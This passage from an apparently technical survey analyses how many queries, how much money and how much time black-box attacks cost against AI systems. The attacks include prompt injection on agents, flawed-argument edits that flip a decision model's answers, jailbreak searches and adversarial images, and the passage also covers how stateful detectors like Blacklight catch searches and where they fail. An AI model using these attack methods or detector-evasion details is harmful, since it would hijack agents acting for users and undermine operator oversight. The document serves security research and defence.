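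The paper gives no derivation for the 1/ε figure, and its abstract describes the same growth as quadratic. Repeated attempts without feedback don't follow 1/ε growth either. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of working, 90 attempts leave a 1% chance of failure and 135 leave a 0.1% chance, so here too the number of attempts grows slowly as the allowed chance of failure shrinks.

The division by I is the more useful part of the theory. When each response gives only weak, noisy evidence, an attacker who gets twice as much information per response needs about half as many responses.

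### What visible output is worth

Kaneko and Baldwin tested this relationship on seven chat models. Their attacks tried to extract a hidden system prompt, elicit harmful content, or recover text that the researchers had made a model forget. An attacker who saw only the model's answer needed about 1,000 queries, one who also saw the scores behind its word choices needed about 100, and one who saw its full written reasoning needed a few dozen.

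For attacks that revised each prompt in light of earlier responses, the number of queries needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the information per query on all seven models. Attacks that only paraphrased a fixed set of prompts needed far more queries, and access to more output made little consistent difference. Making a model's output less random also raised the number of queries an attack needed.

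These counts are at best a rough guide for agents. The victims were chat models without tools, and the attacker always saw the whole response. One of the two adaptive attacks was GCG, which uses gradients, so the counts for open models don't come purely from black-box attacks. Every search also stopped at 2,000 queries, so the figure of about 1,000 may be too low.

An attacker who plants text in someone else's documents gets much less information than one with direct access to the agent. Suppose the attacker wants to know whether a text works 5% or 10% of the time, and will accept a 10% chance of being wrong. With direct access, this takes about 180 trials. If the agent opens only one planted document in ten and the attacker can observe only the successes, it takes about 1,900 documents. Both figures are for testing a single text, and a search compares many.

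### When more feedback doesn't help

Attacker models don't always use extra information well, even though in theory they could ignore it and do no worse. *AutoDojo* varied the feedback in its search while attacking a GPT-4o-mini agent protected by PIGuard, a filter that deletes sentences resembling planted instructions. With its usual feedback, a single count of successes across many user requests, the search succeeded in 28.0% of cases.

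The developers then told the attacker model why each text had failed and gave it the filter's internal scores, and the success rate fell to 23.4%. Once the attacker model was told that the filter was catching its texts, it focused on getting past the filter, and the new texts were worse at making the agent act. The drop was about 18 of 389 cases, so chance may account for some of it, but there was no sign of the large gain that a simple reading of the bits theory would suggest.

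Separate feedback on each user request did seem to help. When the attacker model received this feedback and could tailor its text to each request, success on the travel tasks rose from 8.6% to 15.7% (from 12 to 22 of 140 cases). Travel was the hardest setting for the search, and a single text for all requests had rarely worked there. An attacker who has to plant one text for unknown users couldn't use this feedback even if it were available.

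### A search guided by probabilities

Some commercial models give attackers very informative feedback as part of their normal service. For example, TypeSafe's model Jev answers questions about an input with the probability that a statement is true, a choice from a list of options, or a level on a scale, but doesn't write text. Web services use such models to make decisions, and often act without human review when the model's confidence is high. An attacker with an account can submit drafts of a support ticket or an insurance note and see how the probabilities change.

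In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for edits that would turn Jev's correct decisions into wrong ones. They wrote or adapted 862 questions and tried twelve kinds of edit, with budgets of 64 to 1,024 queries to Jev per question. For most kinds, an attacker model wrote up to 24 edits in each round, Jev answered each edited question, and the attacker's instructions for the next round included the results. The search stopped when an answer was clearly wrong or the budget ran out.

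For a multiple-choice question, the search scored each edit by the probability of the most likely wrong option minus the probability of the correct one. The score could show that an edit had helped even when Jev's answer stayed the same, as with Square Attack's margin for images.

To avoid counting false successes, the researchers attacked only questions that Jev had answered correctly, and used other language models to discard edits that changed the correct answer. They also sent unchanged questions again to measure how often Jev erred without an attack. It erred in 4 of 2,388 calls (0.17%), so random variation explains almost none of the results.

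To see how much the search added, Hu and colleagues compared three stages on 465 pairings of a question with a kind of edit.

| Stage | Correct decisions turned wrong |
|---|---|
| First proposal, no search | 13.1% |
| Searches that had ended within 24 queries | 29.0% |
| Full budget | 43.2% |

The full search more than tripled the success rate, and over half of the gain came within the first 24 queries. This is good evidence that a modest query budget helps an attacker, but weaker evidence that feedback does, because the full search also had more proposals to choose from. Separating the effects of feedback and number of proposals would have required testing an attacker that had the same number of proposals but did not see the probabilities.

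### The kind of edit can matter more than the budget

Overall, the attacks changed 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions to incorrect ones. This rate depended far more on what the attacker wrote than on the query limit.

| Kind of edit | Query budget | Decisions turned wrong | Median queries when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed characters | 1,024 | 24.1% | 578 |
| Synonyms | 256 | 9.1% | 109 |
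| Paraphrased sentence | 64 | 8.0% | 18 |
| New order of options | 128 | 2.4% | 24 |
| A third party's opinion | 96 | 57.5% | 24 |
| Flawed argument for a wrong answer | 96 | 77.2% | 24 |
| Command to return a chosen answer | 96 | 92.0% | 24 |

The search that changed characters had more than ten times the query budget of the one that wrote flawed arguments, but succeeded less than a third as often. It used 633,022 queries in total, more than the other eleven searches combined. An attacker gains little from a thorough search of edits that barely affect the decision.

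One test question asked what a complete reply to a bank customer should contain. The customer wanted to know how many disposable cards they could create per day, so the correct option was "limit". Jev still chose it with full confidence after the researchers paraphrased the question. When they added an argument that the number of cards depends on the account balance, Jev chose "balance" with at least 0.96 confidence.

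A flawed argument contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for commands has nothing obvious to catch. Hu and colleagues found typical command phrases in only 17 of 536 arguments, and the arguments without them worked just as often.

The main doubt about these figures is whether the arguments left the correct answer unchanged, since language models made that judgement. When the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 label 52 successful edits, its labels matched the various reviewing models' verdicts only 65% to 75% of the time. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but labelling errors can't explain the whole gap between 77.2% and 9.1%. Even if a third of the successful arguments were invalid, about half of all the arguments would still have worked.

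The same flawed arguments, without any further search, also turned 55% to 96% of correct decisions wrong on eight open models other than Jev. An effective type of attack can evidently carry over to a second model even when the attacker makes no queries to it. However, these were decision models, and the result may not extend to agents trained to resist planted text.

A wrong answer is also less useful to the attacker if the service doesn't act on it. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, 13.8% of attacks led to a wrong automatic action, counting only questions that Jev had answered correctly and confidently before the attack. But the searches stopped soon after the answer became wrong and weren't aimed at raising Jev's confidence in it. An attacker who knew about the threshold could use the remaining queries to raise it, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more than 13.8% of the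 time.

### More rounds or more restarts

Longer searches helped less in the AutoDojo tests. The success rate against the same filtered GPT-4o-mini agent rose from 26.0% after two rounds to 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve, a gain of 4.8 percentage points for six times as many rounds. Success on the banking and chat tasks had stopped improving by the sixth round, while most of the gain on the travel tasks came later, so a fixed budget can be larger than needed for some tasks and too small for others.

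AutoDojo starts from published attacks and uses an attacker model that already writes well, so much of the work was done before the first round. These figures therefore do not mean that the search was useless. An attacker with poorer starting texts might gain more from later rounds.

An attacker can also use extra queries to start again rather than continue the same run. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice for three evolutionary methods that use a language model to write programs. The tasks were scheduling, planning data transfers and geometry rather than attacks, but the methods have the same basic structure as many of the attacks. The researchers ran each method 40 times from separate starts, with 200 iterations per run, and recorded every score. They could then calculate the expected result of any smaller budget, such as the best score from 10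 runs of 80 iterations.

The best method depended on the budget. In the data-transfer task, the method that was worst with one run was best with 40.

| Method | Expected score, 1 run | Expected best score, 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 (third) | 1.82 (first) |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 (second) | 1.52 (third) |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 (first) | 1.59 (second) |

A method that typically gets good results does well when the budget allows only one run. With 40 runs, only the best result counts, so a method whose results vary widely can outperform it.

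The best way to divide a budget between the number of runs and their length also varied. With about 800 proposals on one scheduling task, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations, and OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22. An attacker can't take a general rule from these results, and Oved and colleagues don't offer a way to predict the best division without first trying many.

Published rankings of attack methods, including AutoDojo's comparison of five attacks at one small budget, are therefore less informative than they look. A test at a single budget can show that an attack is good enough to worry about, but not which method an attacker willing to make more queries should choose.

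Larger searches are also more likely to exploit errors in the scoring. The highest-scoring program in Oved and colleagues' study scheduled only one of the 100 transactions it was supposed to schedule, but the checking program accepted it. Hu and colleagues met the same problem when their attacker model added wrong options to Jev's questions. The apparent success rate fell from 38.4% to 8.3% after they removed invalid cases, including many where the added option was also correct.

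### Why success levels off

If each attempt succeeded independently with a probability of 4.7%, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds would be 1 − 0.953ⁿ, which is 38% for 10 attempts and 99% for 100. An attacker who kept trying would then eventually break any system, and a low success rate would only determine how long it takes.

Treating attempts as independent, with the same chance of success each time, overestimates the success rate when some cases are harder than others. In the JevAdvBench sample, the first proposal worked 13.1% of the time, so 24 such attempts should have succeeded in 97% of cases. The attacker succeeded in only 29.0%, even though it could learn from the responses. It succeeded quickly on the easy cases, so most of the later attempts were on hard ones.

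System cards, developers' reports on a new model's abilities and safety, provide some of the best data on how success depends on the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan. Strong planted instructions succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The table compares these rates with two simple models. In the first, every case has the same 4.7% chance per attempt. In the second, 60% of cases have a 7.8% chance per attempt and the other 40% have a 0.08% chance.

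| Attempts | Measured | All cases alike | Two groups of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 33.7% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% | 63.1% |
| 1,000 | – | 100% | 82.0% |

The two-group model is only an illustration, since a model with three adjustable numbers can usually fit three measurements. But it shows how the same success rate for one attempt can lead to very different results after many. If all cases are alike, the attacker is almost sure to succeed within 100 attempts, whereas with two groups the attacker has still not succeeded in more than a third of cases. Another 900 attempts succeed in only about half of those.

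Results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, follow the same pattern. VentureBeat reported that attacks on the model while it operated a computer through its graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the cumulative rate would have passed 99% by the 24th attempt. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without the safeguards, so for this model the kind of work the agent was doing made more difference than going from one attempt to 200.

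Newer models do considerably better. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases on a general Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The 33.6% figure for Opus 4.5 came from a different test, so comparing it with these results would be misleading. In Anthropic's own browser tests, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, so the same attack would probably succeed in less than about 2.3% of similar scenarios.

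It is hard to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts from a rate of 2.0% after 15. The rate would rise to about 74% if all cases were equally difficult, but would stay at 2% if 2% of cases were easy and the rest impossible. Only a test with more attempts can show which is closer to the truth. Anthropic has also released newer models since July, and its November system card, reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), has a section on prompt injection.

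Other published rates give the percentage of individual attempts that succeeded, not the percentage of targets breached at least once. In one browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment but reported the success rate per attempt. A rate of 1% could mean that the attacker succeeded once in every environment, or that it succeeded every time in one environment out of a hundred and never in the others. OpenAI's indirect tests of its GPT-5.6 models, described in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, have the same ambiguity, with average success rates of 2.94% to 3.77% of attempts. The two measures can differ widely. In Hofer and colleagues' results for GPT-5, only 4.7% of individual attempts succeeded, but each task pair faced up to 24 attempts (four runs with six tests each), and at least one attempt succeeded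 against 30% of the pairs.

Unequal difficulty also affects how an attacker should divide a budget of attempts. Under the two-group model, and assuming that moving to a new case uses up no attempts, 1,000 attempts would produce about 47 successes if each were made on a different case. Ten attempts on each of 100 cases would produce about 34, and 100 attempts on each of ten cases about six. An attacker who will steal from anyone therefore does best by trying many victims briefly. An attacker who wants one particular company's files has to keep trying the same case, and after 100 failures that case almost certainly belongs to the hard group, so the next attempt has less than a one in a thousand chance of succeeding.

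## What an attack costs in money and time

Papers often report a small query count for an attack, such as 70 or 164, but these counts usually average only the successful searches and so understate the cost. An attacker also pays for the failed searches and for the models that write and grade the candidates, and each attempt takes time. In one experiment that ran the same search on the same tasks, each success cost about $6 on one commercial model and about $340 on another, including the failed searches.

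### A cost formula

An attacker who tests a candidate pays for the victim query, for the calls to the attacker model and the grader, and for the time the environment is in use. Call the sum of these k, the cost of one test. The cost per compromised victim is then

C = (F/N + k · [q₁ + q₀ · (1 − p)/p]) / m + d.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F | One-off preparation, such as training an attacker or building a simulator |
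| N | Number of successful inputs that share this preparation |
| q₁ | Average number of tests in a search that succeeds |
| q₀ | Average number of tests in a search that fails |
| p | Share of searches that succeed |
| m | Number of victims on which one successful input works |
| d | Cost of getting the input in front of each victim |

The term (1 − p)/p is the average number of failed searches per successful one. It rises from 1/9 at a success rate of 90% to 9 at a success rate of 10%. Failed searches also tend to be the longest, because they run until the query budget runs out, so they make up nearly all of the cost at low success rates.

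The same formula gives the attacker's working time if k is the duration of a test instead of its price. Time is easier to reduce than money because an attacker can often run many tests at once.

### The genetic attack on AgentDojo

*SecPO* reports enough figures to apply the formula to a real search. It recreates Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary attack, which it calls genetic, and runs it on 80 AgentDojo cases: 48 office tasks, 20 chat tasks and 12 travel tasks. In each round, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed up to eight texts. A search ended after the first round that produced a success, or when it used up its budget of 800 tests.

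Each of the 800 tests plants one text in a fresh environment and runs the agent through its whole task, so a single test can involve several calls to the victim's model. The 800 excludes calls to the attacker model and the grader. The dollar figures appear to include those calls, since the researchers later cut the cost by using cheaper models as attacker and grader, but the paper gives no breakdown.

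The averages in the paper cover only the successful cases. For GPT-5.5, a success took 164 tests and cost $8.64 on average, or about 5.3 cents per test. At that price, a failed search of 800 tests costs about $42. The attack failed on 71 cases and succeeded on nine, or 7.9 failures per success, which adds $332 and brings the total to about $341 per success. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attack failed only once for every nine successes, which adds $3.40 per success to the average of $2.68.

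| Victim | Cases broken, of 80 | Average tests, successes only | Average cost, successes only | Cost per success, failures included | The same, stopping at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72 (90.0%) | 70 | $2.68 | $6 | $2.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 (11.3%) | 164 | $8.64 | $341 | $24 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65 (81.3%) | 26 | $0.88 | $7 | $1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with Meta-SecAlign, an older defence | 63 (78.8%) | 109 | $5.92 | $18 | $7 |
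| Qwen3.6-27B with SecPO's training | 7 (8.8%) | 227 | $34.90 | $1,318 | $295 |

GPT-5.5 is 56 times as expensive to attack as Gemini 3.1 Pro when failures are included, and about three times as expensive when only successes are counted. Including failures can also change how models rank by cost. A success on the ordinary Qwen model cost a third as much as one on Gemini, but the search failed almost twice as often on Qwen, so the full costs are about the same.

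The estimate assumes that every failed search ran all 800 tests at the same price per test as the successful ones. Some may have run fewer, because the search throws out texts it has already tried, but long searches seem to cost slightly more per test. The median success on GPT-5.5 took 29 tests and $1.44, or 5.0 cents per test, while dividing the average cost by the average number of tests gives 5.3 cents. Neither effect looks large enough to change the estimate much.

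The small number of successes matters more. The paper gives the success rate on the model with SecPO's training a 95% confidence interval of 3.6% to 17.2%. The cost per success would be about $3,300 at the lower end and $630 at the upper end. Nine successes on GPT-5.5 against seven on the trained Qwen model is also no evidence that GPT-5.5 is easier to break. The fourfold difference in cost comes mostly from the price of a test, which was 15 cents on the trained model. It is unclear why that price was so high, since a test on the same model without the training cost 3 cents. The attacker model may have reasoned at greater length when its texts kept failing, and more money may have gone to repeats that the search then discarded.

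#### Giving up early

An attacker can save money by giving up on a case before reaching 800 tests. On GPT-5.5, five of the nine successes came within 29 tests, while the other four took more than 330 on average. With a limit of 29 tests per case, an attacker would have spent at most $122 on all 80 cases, a fourteenth of the full cost, and still succeeded on five, at about $24 per success.

The last column of the table applies the same rule to each victim, setting the limit at the median number of tests in successful searches against that victim. These figures are slightly optimistic for the attacker, because a real attacker would not know that median in advance. They still show that the $341 cost comes from continuing to search on hard cases.

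#### Cheaper attacker models

The choice of attacker model also affects the price. *SecPO* estimates that testing all 80 cases would cost under $200 with MiniMax-M3.1-Flash writing the texts and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash grading them, even if every search failed and ran to its limit. That is 64,000 tests at about 0.3 cents each, compared with 3 to 15 cents each in the original setup.

If the cheaper models had broken the same nine cases on GPT-5.5, a success would have cost no more than $22 without any early stopping. That figure is doubtful because the researchers published no success rates for the cheaper setup, and weaker texts could easily cancel the saving. A full agent run on GPT-5.5 may also cost more than 0.3 cents alone. Still, a dollar estimate based on one attacker model can be wrong by a factor of ten or more for another.

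#### Waiting for the victim

The time a search takes depends on whether the attacker can run the victim agent directly. Suppose each run takes 30 seconds. An attacker who has an account with the same assistant and tests eight texts at once can finish 100 rounds in 50 minutes, plus the time to write and grade the texts. If the attacker can only send emails to an employee whose assistant reads one of them each day, an average successful search on GPT-5.5, which needs 164 tests, would take more than five months, and a failed search of 800 tests would take over two years.

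The experiment is closer to the easy situation, so the costs in the table are low estimates for an attacker who has less access.

### Training once or searching every time

For attacks on policies, preparation can take much of the total time. SEBA, which trains a generator to perturb camera images, needs 160,000 environment steps and 800,000 victim queries to prepare. At ten steps or queries per second, the steps take 4.4 hours and the queries take 22.2 hours. The two overlap because the victim also has to respond at every real step, so preparation takes about 22 hours in total.

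Ten steps per second is realistic for a physical robot, but a simulator can run much faster, and a copy of the policy on a good GPU can process many images at once. At 1,000 queries per second, the 800,000 queries would take about 13 minutes. An attacker with a private copy then mainly needs computing time to prepare, including time for the 200,000 updates that Huang and colleagues used to train the world model. Their query counts don't include this computing time.

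With a physical robot, the world model cuts robot time from 22 hours to 4.4 hours. OPTIMAL would need more than four and a half days of continuous operation.

SimBA and Square Attack need no preparation, but they search again at every step, with 400 and 202 queries respectively. SEBA's preparation pays for itself after n attacked steps, where

n = (800,000 + 160,000 · r) / s.

Here s is the number of queries the rival attack makes per step, and r is the cost of one environment step divided by the cost of one victim query.

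| | Break-even with SimBA (s = 400) | Break-even with Square Attack (s = 202) |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps cost nothing (r = 0) | 2,000 steps, or 3 minutes 20 seconds | 3,961 steps, or 6 minutes 36 seconds |
| One environment step costs as much as ten queries (r = 10) | 6,000 steps, or 10 minutes | 11,882 steps, or about 20 minutes |

The times assume a victim that acts ten times a second. Even with expensive environment steps, SEBA is cheaper for anyone who wants to disrupt a robot for more than about 20 minutes. It is wasteful for short attacks, because an attacker could disturb 50 frames with 20,000 SimBA queries, a fortieth of what SEBA uses in preparation.

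However, the attacker often can't use the option that takes fewer queries, because a moving robot doesn't pause long enough before each action for 400 queries. The comparison also applies only to a single trained generator. If the attacker has to train a new one for each task, each takes another 800,000 queries, and each task has its own break-even point.

### One input, many victims

A universal attack can be expensive to find but cheap per victim, because the attacker spreads the search cost over m victims. A text that costs $341 to find and works on 1,000 inboxes costs about 34 cents per inbox, plus delivery. The genetic attack provides no evidence of such a saving, because it fits each text to one known request.

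AutoDojo's results give a better idea of how much searching an attack takes, because its texts have to work across many requests. If each round tries every pairing once, its six rounds took about 11 agent runs per hijacked request on GPT-4o-mini and 333 on Claude Haiku 4.5. Once a text works, using it against more users takes no further search. Yang and colleagues' week of GPU time on a patterned ball for attacking robots was also shared across tasks and policies, at about six and a half GPU-hours for each pairing of the two.

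Attacks can also be reused across different companies' models. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) altered images slightly so that commercial models would describe something else, such as a train instead of a butterfly. Their attack, VISTA, covers parts of an image to see which ones most affect a model's description, then computes the perturbation on open models, concentrating on those parts. One version runs the covering step on the victim model, while the other runs it on an open model, Qwen3-VL, and never queries the victim. The researchers also tested a version of an older attack, AttackVLM, that uses about 800 victim queries.

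| | VISTA, observing the victim | VISTA, observing an open model | AttackVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim queries per image | 121 | 0 | 800 |
| Fees for those queries | $0.15 to $0.21 | None | Not given |
| Time per image | 9 minutes | 9 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Success on GPT-5 | 97% | 93% | 3% |
| Success on Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85% | 81% | 2% |
| Success on Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 64% | 0% |

The attack that made the most queries almost never worked. The attack that made no queries to the victim still made the same 121 queries to the open model and used about nine minutes of GPU time per image in total. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, that is 30 cents per image, more than the fees for querying the victim. Stopping the computation early cut its main part from 6.4 minutes to 3.3, with a loss of one percentage point on each victim.

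The images from the open model are not made for a particular victim model, so the same image can be used against all three. The three success rates add up to an average of 2.4 models fooled per image, or less than four minutes of computing per fooled model. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also uploaded 100 of these images through the models' ordinary websites and report a 92% success rate.

An attack counted as successful even if the model's description was only moderately similar to that of the target picture. All three of the target's keywords appeared in 19% of descriptions from GPT-5, 16% from Gemini and 10% from Claude. An attacker who needs a precise false description would have to make several images for each one that works, and a false description does not by itself make an agent do anything harmful.

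### How query totals grow with resistance

*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) gives an unusually complete breakdown of the queries used. Young attacked ten models with 100 harmful requests each, using a method that runs several conversations with the victim at once and drops those that make little progress. The victims were chatbots without tools, but the totals include failed searches and separate calls to the victim from calls to the attacker model and the grader.

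| Victim | Requests that succeeded, of 100 | Victim queries | All calls | All calls per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 | 115 | 893 | 9 |
| Kimi K2 | 97 | 1,269 | 4,170 | 43 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78 | 8,038 | 24,456 | 314 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 73 | 7,974 | 24,301 | 333 |
| MiniMax M2 | 55 | 4,260 | 13,063 | 238 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42 | 2,804 | 8,658 | 206 |

Attacking the whole set of requests cost 27 times as much on GPT-OSS 20B as on Mistral Large 3. The cost per success was highest on GPT-OSS 120B, at 37 times that on Mistral. This gap is much larger than the success rates would suggest, which were 73% on GPT-OSS 120B and 100% on Mistral.

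Kimi K2 Thinking had the lowest attack success rate, but the attack used only about a third as many calls on it as on either GPT-OSS model. The attack succeeded on only 42 requests. It probably used fewer calls because the method drops conversations that make no progress, so a firm refusal ends the search early, while partial answers prolong it. Giving up early brings the same saving in the genetic attack, and it helps the attacker, who can move on to another request or model.

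Victim queries made up a third of all calls across the ten models. On Mistral Large 3 they were 13%, because the attacker model wrote a set of opening messages for each request and usually needed to send only one. Counting only victim queries would therefore miss most of the calls used to attack the weakest models.

Young estimates that all 97,501 calls cost about $2,400, or $2.86 for each of the 839 successes. The count of successes is somewhat uncertain because the same model, DeepSeek V3.1, wrote the attacks and judged the results. A separate safety model agreed with its judgement in 79% of a sample of 500 conversations.

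### Metrics that include cost

Under two proposals from 2026, researchers would report the effort an attack takes along with its success rate. Both proposals come from research on users who try to get harmful content out of a chatbot.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures effort in floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. Running L tokens through a model with N parameters takes about 2NL operations. The total includes the operations of the victim, the attacker model and the judge, along with any gradient calculations. The paper plots the success rate against the average computation per request, counting requests on which the attack failed, and marks the point at which the attack has succeeded on half of the requests.

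Attacks with the same success rate can require very different amounts of computation. On an 8-billion-parameter model without safety training, three attacks all succeeded on every request within ten steps. GCG, the gradient-based attack, needed 59 trillion operations to reach the halfway point, while an attack that picks from eight ready-made disguises needed 9 trillion.

The measure also mixes a model's resistance with its size. GCG needed 20 times as many operations to reach the halfway point on a 7-billion-parameter model as on one with 0.5 billion, mostly because running a model about 15 times as large takes about 15 times as many operations. For small models, the judge can account for most of the operations. The ready-made disguises reached the halfway point on the 0.5-billion model after 8.2 trillion operations, but even ten full responses from that model would take only about 3 trillion.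 The rest went to the judge, which has 8 billion parameters. An attacker who can read the response may not need a judge.

Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that counting operations leaves out delays, memory limits and the chance to run work in parallel, and that their score treats all harmful responses as equally serious. The count also omits the risk of detection. Outsiders cannot calculate the operations for a closed model without knowing its number of parameters, which companies often keep secret.

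Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, count calls to the victim instead, because each one gives the operator another chance to notice the attack. A failed attack scores 0, and a successful one scores

1 − 0.2 · (K/N)²,

where K is now the number of victim calls after the first, and N is the largest number allowed. A success halfway through the budget scores 0.95, and one at the very end scores 0.8. The average over all requests is the adjusted success rate.

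Their results show a weakness in the formula. For PAIR, an attack in which a language model rewrites the request up to 20 times, the adjusted rate was exactly 20% below the ordinary one on all three victims, for example 48% instead of 60%. The experiment ran every PAIR search to its limit, so every success received the maximum penalty, whether it came early or late.

Dividing by each attack's own budget also makes comparisons between attacks misleading. Succeeding on the twentieth call lowers PAIR's score by a fifth. For GCG, which has a budget of 250, it lowers the score by about a thousandth, although the operator has had just as many chances to notice the attack.

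The score leaves out money and the attacker's own computing, as Menon and Cheng intended. It also ignores how many calls the failed cases used, because a failed case scores zero whether the attacker made one attempt or 800. An operator can detect those calls too, and in the estimate for GPT-5.5 under the genetic attack, the 71 failed cases account for about 97% of all tests.

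## Whether operators can detect the search or limit what it gains

Most published experiments attack a system that answers every query and never reacts. The operator of a live system can watch its logs for the pattern a search leaves and cut the attacker off, or restrict the agent so that a successful attack gains little. Detection works best against searches that send thousands of similar images to a classifier, and is poorly suited to agents. Restricting what planted text can make an agent do has worked better, although the strictest designs also stop the agent from finishing many of its users' tasks.

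### How stateful detection works

A black-box search on images usually sends the same picture many times with small changes. Each query looks harmless by itself, but few ordinary users send hundreds of near-copies of one picture.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector based on this difference. The detector keeps a record of each user's recent images. A neural network, trained to give similar-looking images similar lists, turns every image into a short list of numbers. When a new image arrives, the detector measures its average distance from the most similar images on record. If that distance is below a threshold, the service treats the query as part of an attack and closes the account. The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of an ordinary image collection would trigger it.

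One measure of a detector's success is the number of accounts an attacker would have to open. If a search takes 10,000 queries and each account is caught and closed after 50, the attacker needs 200 accounts. That is a serious obstacle if each account needs a new credit card, but a minor one if accounts are free.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each query with earlier queries from every account, so opening new accounts no longer helps an attacker. The settings below come from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023), which used them for large photographs.

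1. Blacklight rounds each pixel value to a coarse level. The levels are 50 steps apart on a scale from 0 to 255, so a change of a few steps usually disappears.
2. It slides a window of 50 values along the rounded image and turns the contents of each window into a hash, a short code that is always the same for the same contents.
3. It keeps 50 of these hashes as the image's fingerprint.
4. It counts how many of the hashes also appear in the fingerprint of an earlier query.
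5. If the count exceeds a threshold, it flags the query, and the service can refuse to answer.

Blacklight flagged most attacks within two to six queries, although the attacks typically needed thousands. When the service refused every flagged query, no attack succeeded. With the 2019 detector, 78% to 100% of attacks still succeeded if the attacker continued after an alarm. That detector clears its record after each alarm, so it flagged less than 2% of the attack queries.

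Most of these results came from attacks that were not designed to evade such detectors. Adaptive attackers have since defeated Blacklight and similar detectors, as Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) report in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*.

### False alarms, and why video makes them worse

A looser definition of "similar" catches more attacks but also flags more ordinary queries. Hooda and colleagues proved a limit on this trade-off. If a detector has a false-alarm rate of α, the share of attack queries that it catches is at most

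P( ‖δ‖ ≤ K · M / (1 − α) ).

δ is the random change the attacker adds to an image, and M is the average distance between two natural images. K is 1 if the detector's measure of similarity exactly follows the real distances between images, and larger if it distorts them. The right-hand side of the inequality is the widest threshold the detector can use without exceeding its false-alarm rate.

Suppose K is 1, α is 1% and the attacker's changes have a length of 4. If natural images are 100 apart on average, the threshold can be as high as 101, so the formula allows the detector to catch every change. If the natural images are frames from one camera, only 2 apart on average, the threshold can't exceed 2.02, and the detector misses every change.

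The formula also makes detectors look better than they are, because α is the chance that one pair of natural images matches, while a live detector compares each query with every image it has stored. If one pair in a million matches by chance and the detector has stored a million independent images, an ordinary query has a 63% chance of matching at least one.

*Against All Odds* (2020) describes a team that gave up some detection to avoid false alarms in a competition on recognising malicious files. The rules capped false alarms at 1%, and the organisers could resubmit harmless files to check. The team therefore chose not to store every incoming file, and its detector compared new files only with those it had already judged malicious.

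At ten frames a second, a robot's camera produces 864,000 images a day, nearly all very similar to the one before. This is close to the worst case for detecting an attacker's search. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean 864 false alarms a day, and a detector that looks only for similar images would produce far more.

Lee and colleagues measured the problem by hiding attack queries among 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 stills from video cameras. The table gives their averages over five attacks on ImageNet photographs.

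| Detector | Attack queries caught | Ordinary queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues' two-phase detector | 100% | 6% |

Most of Blacklight's false alarms came from the camera stills. Tuning removed them, but the detector then missed nearly half of the attack queries. (The paper's written definitions of the two rates would make them add up to 100%, so the column headings follow the usual meanings.)

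The two-phase detector first collects groups of similar queries, much as Blacklight does, then examines how the classifier's probability for the first image's label changes over each group. In a search, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the probability tends to drift, whereas in ordinary camera stills it mostly moves up and down at random. A standard statistical test measures whether neighbouring values are related, and the detector raises an alarm if chance alone would produce a relationship this strong less than 2.5% of the time. The test needs at least 15 similar queries, and on ImageNet the detector took about 45 queries on average to identify an attack.

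Lee and colleagues tested only classifiers, and this second phase may not work for a robot policy. As an arm reaches for a cup, the camera image and the policy's chosen movements both change smoothly, so consecutive outputs are related even when nobody is attacking.

*Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (2017) instead uses the similarity between frames. Its detector predicts the current camera image from earlier ones and uses that prediction to judge the image that arrives. It needs no record of the attacker's search, so it could in principle catch an attack prepared elsewhere. But the researchers considered only attackers who ignored the detector, and left those who adapt to it as an open problem.

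### What an agent's operator can see

SEBA sends no queries to the victim during the attack, so an operator could notice its search only during training, and only if the attacker trains against the hosted policy rather than a private copy. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their detection method can't detect attacks developed entirely offline.

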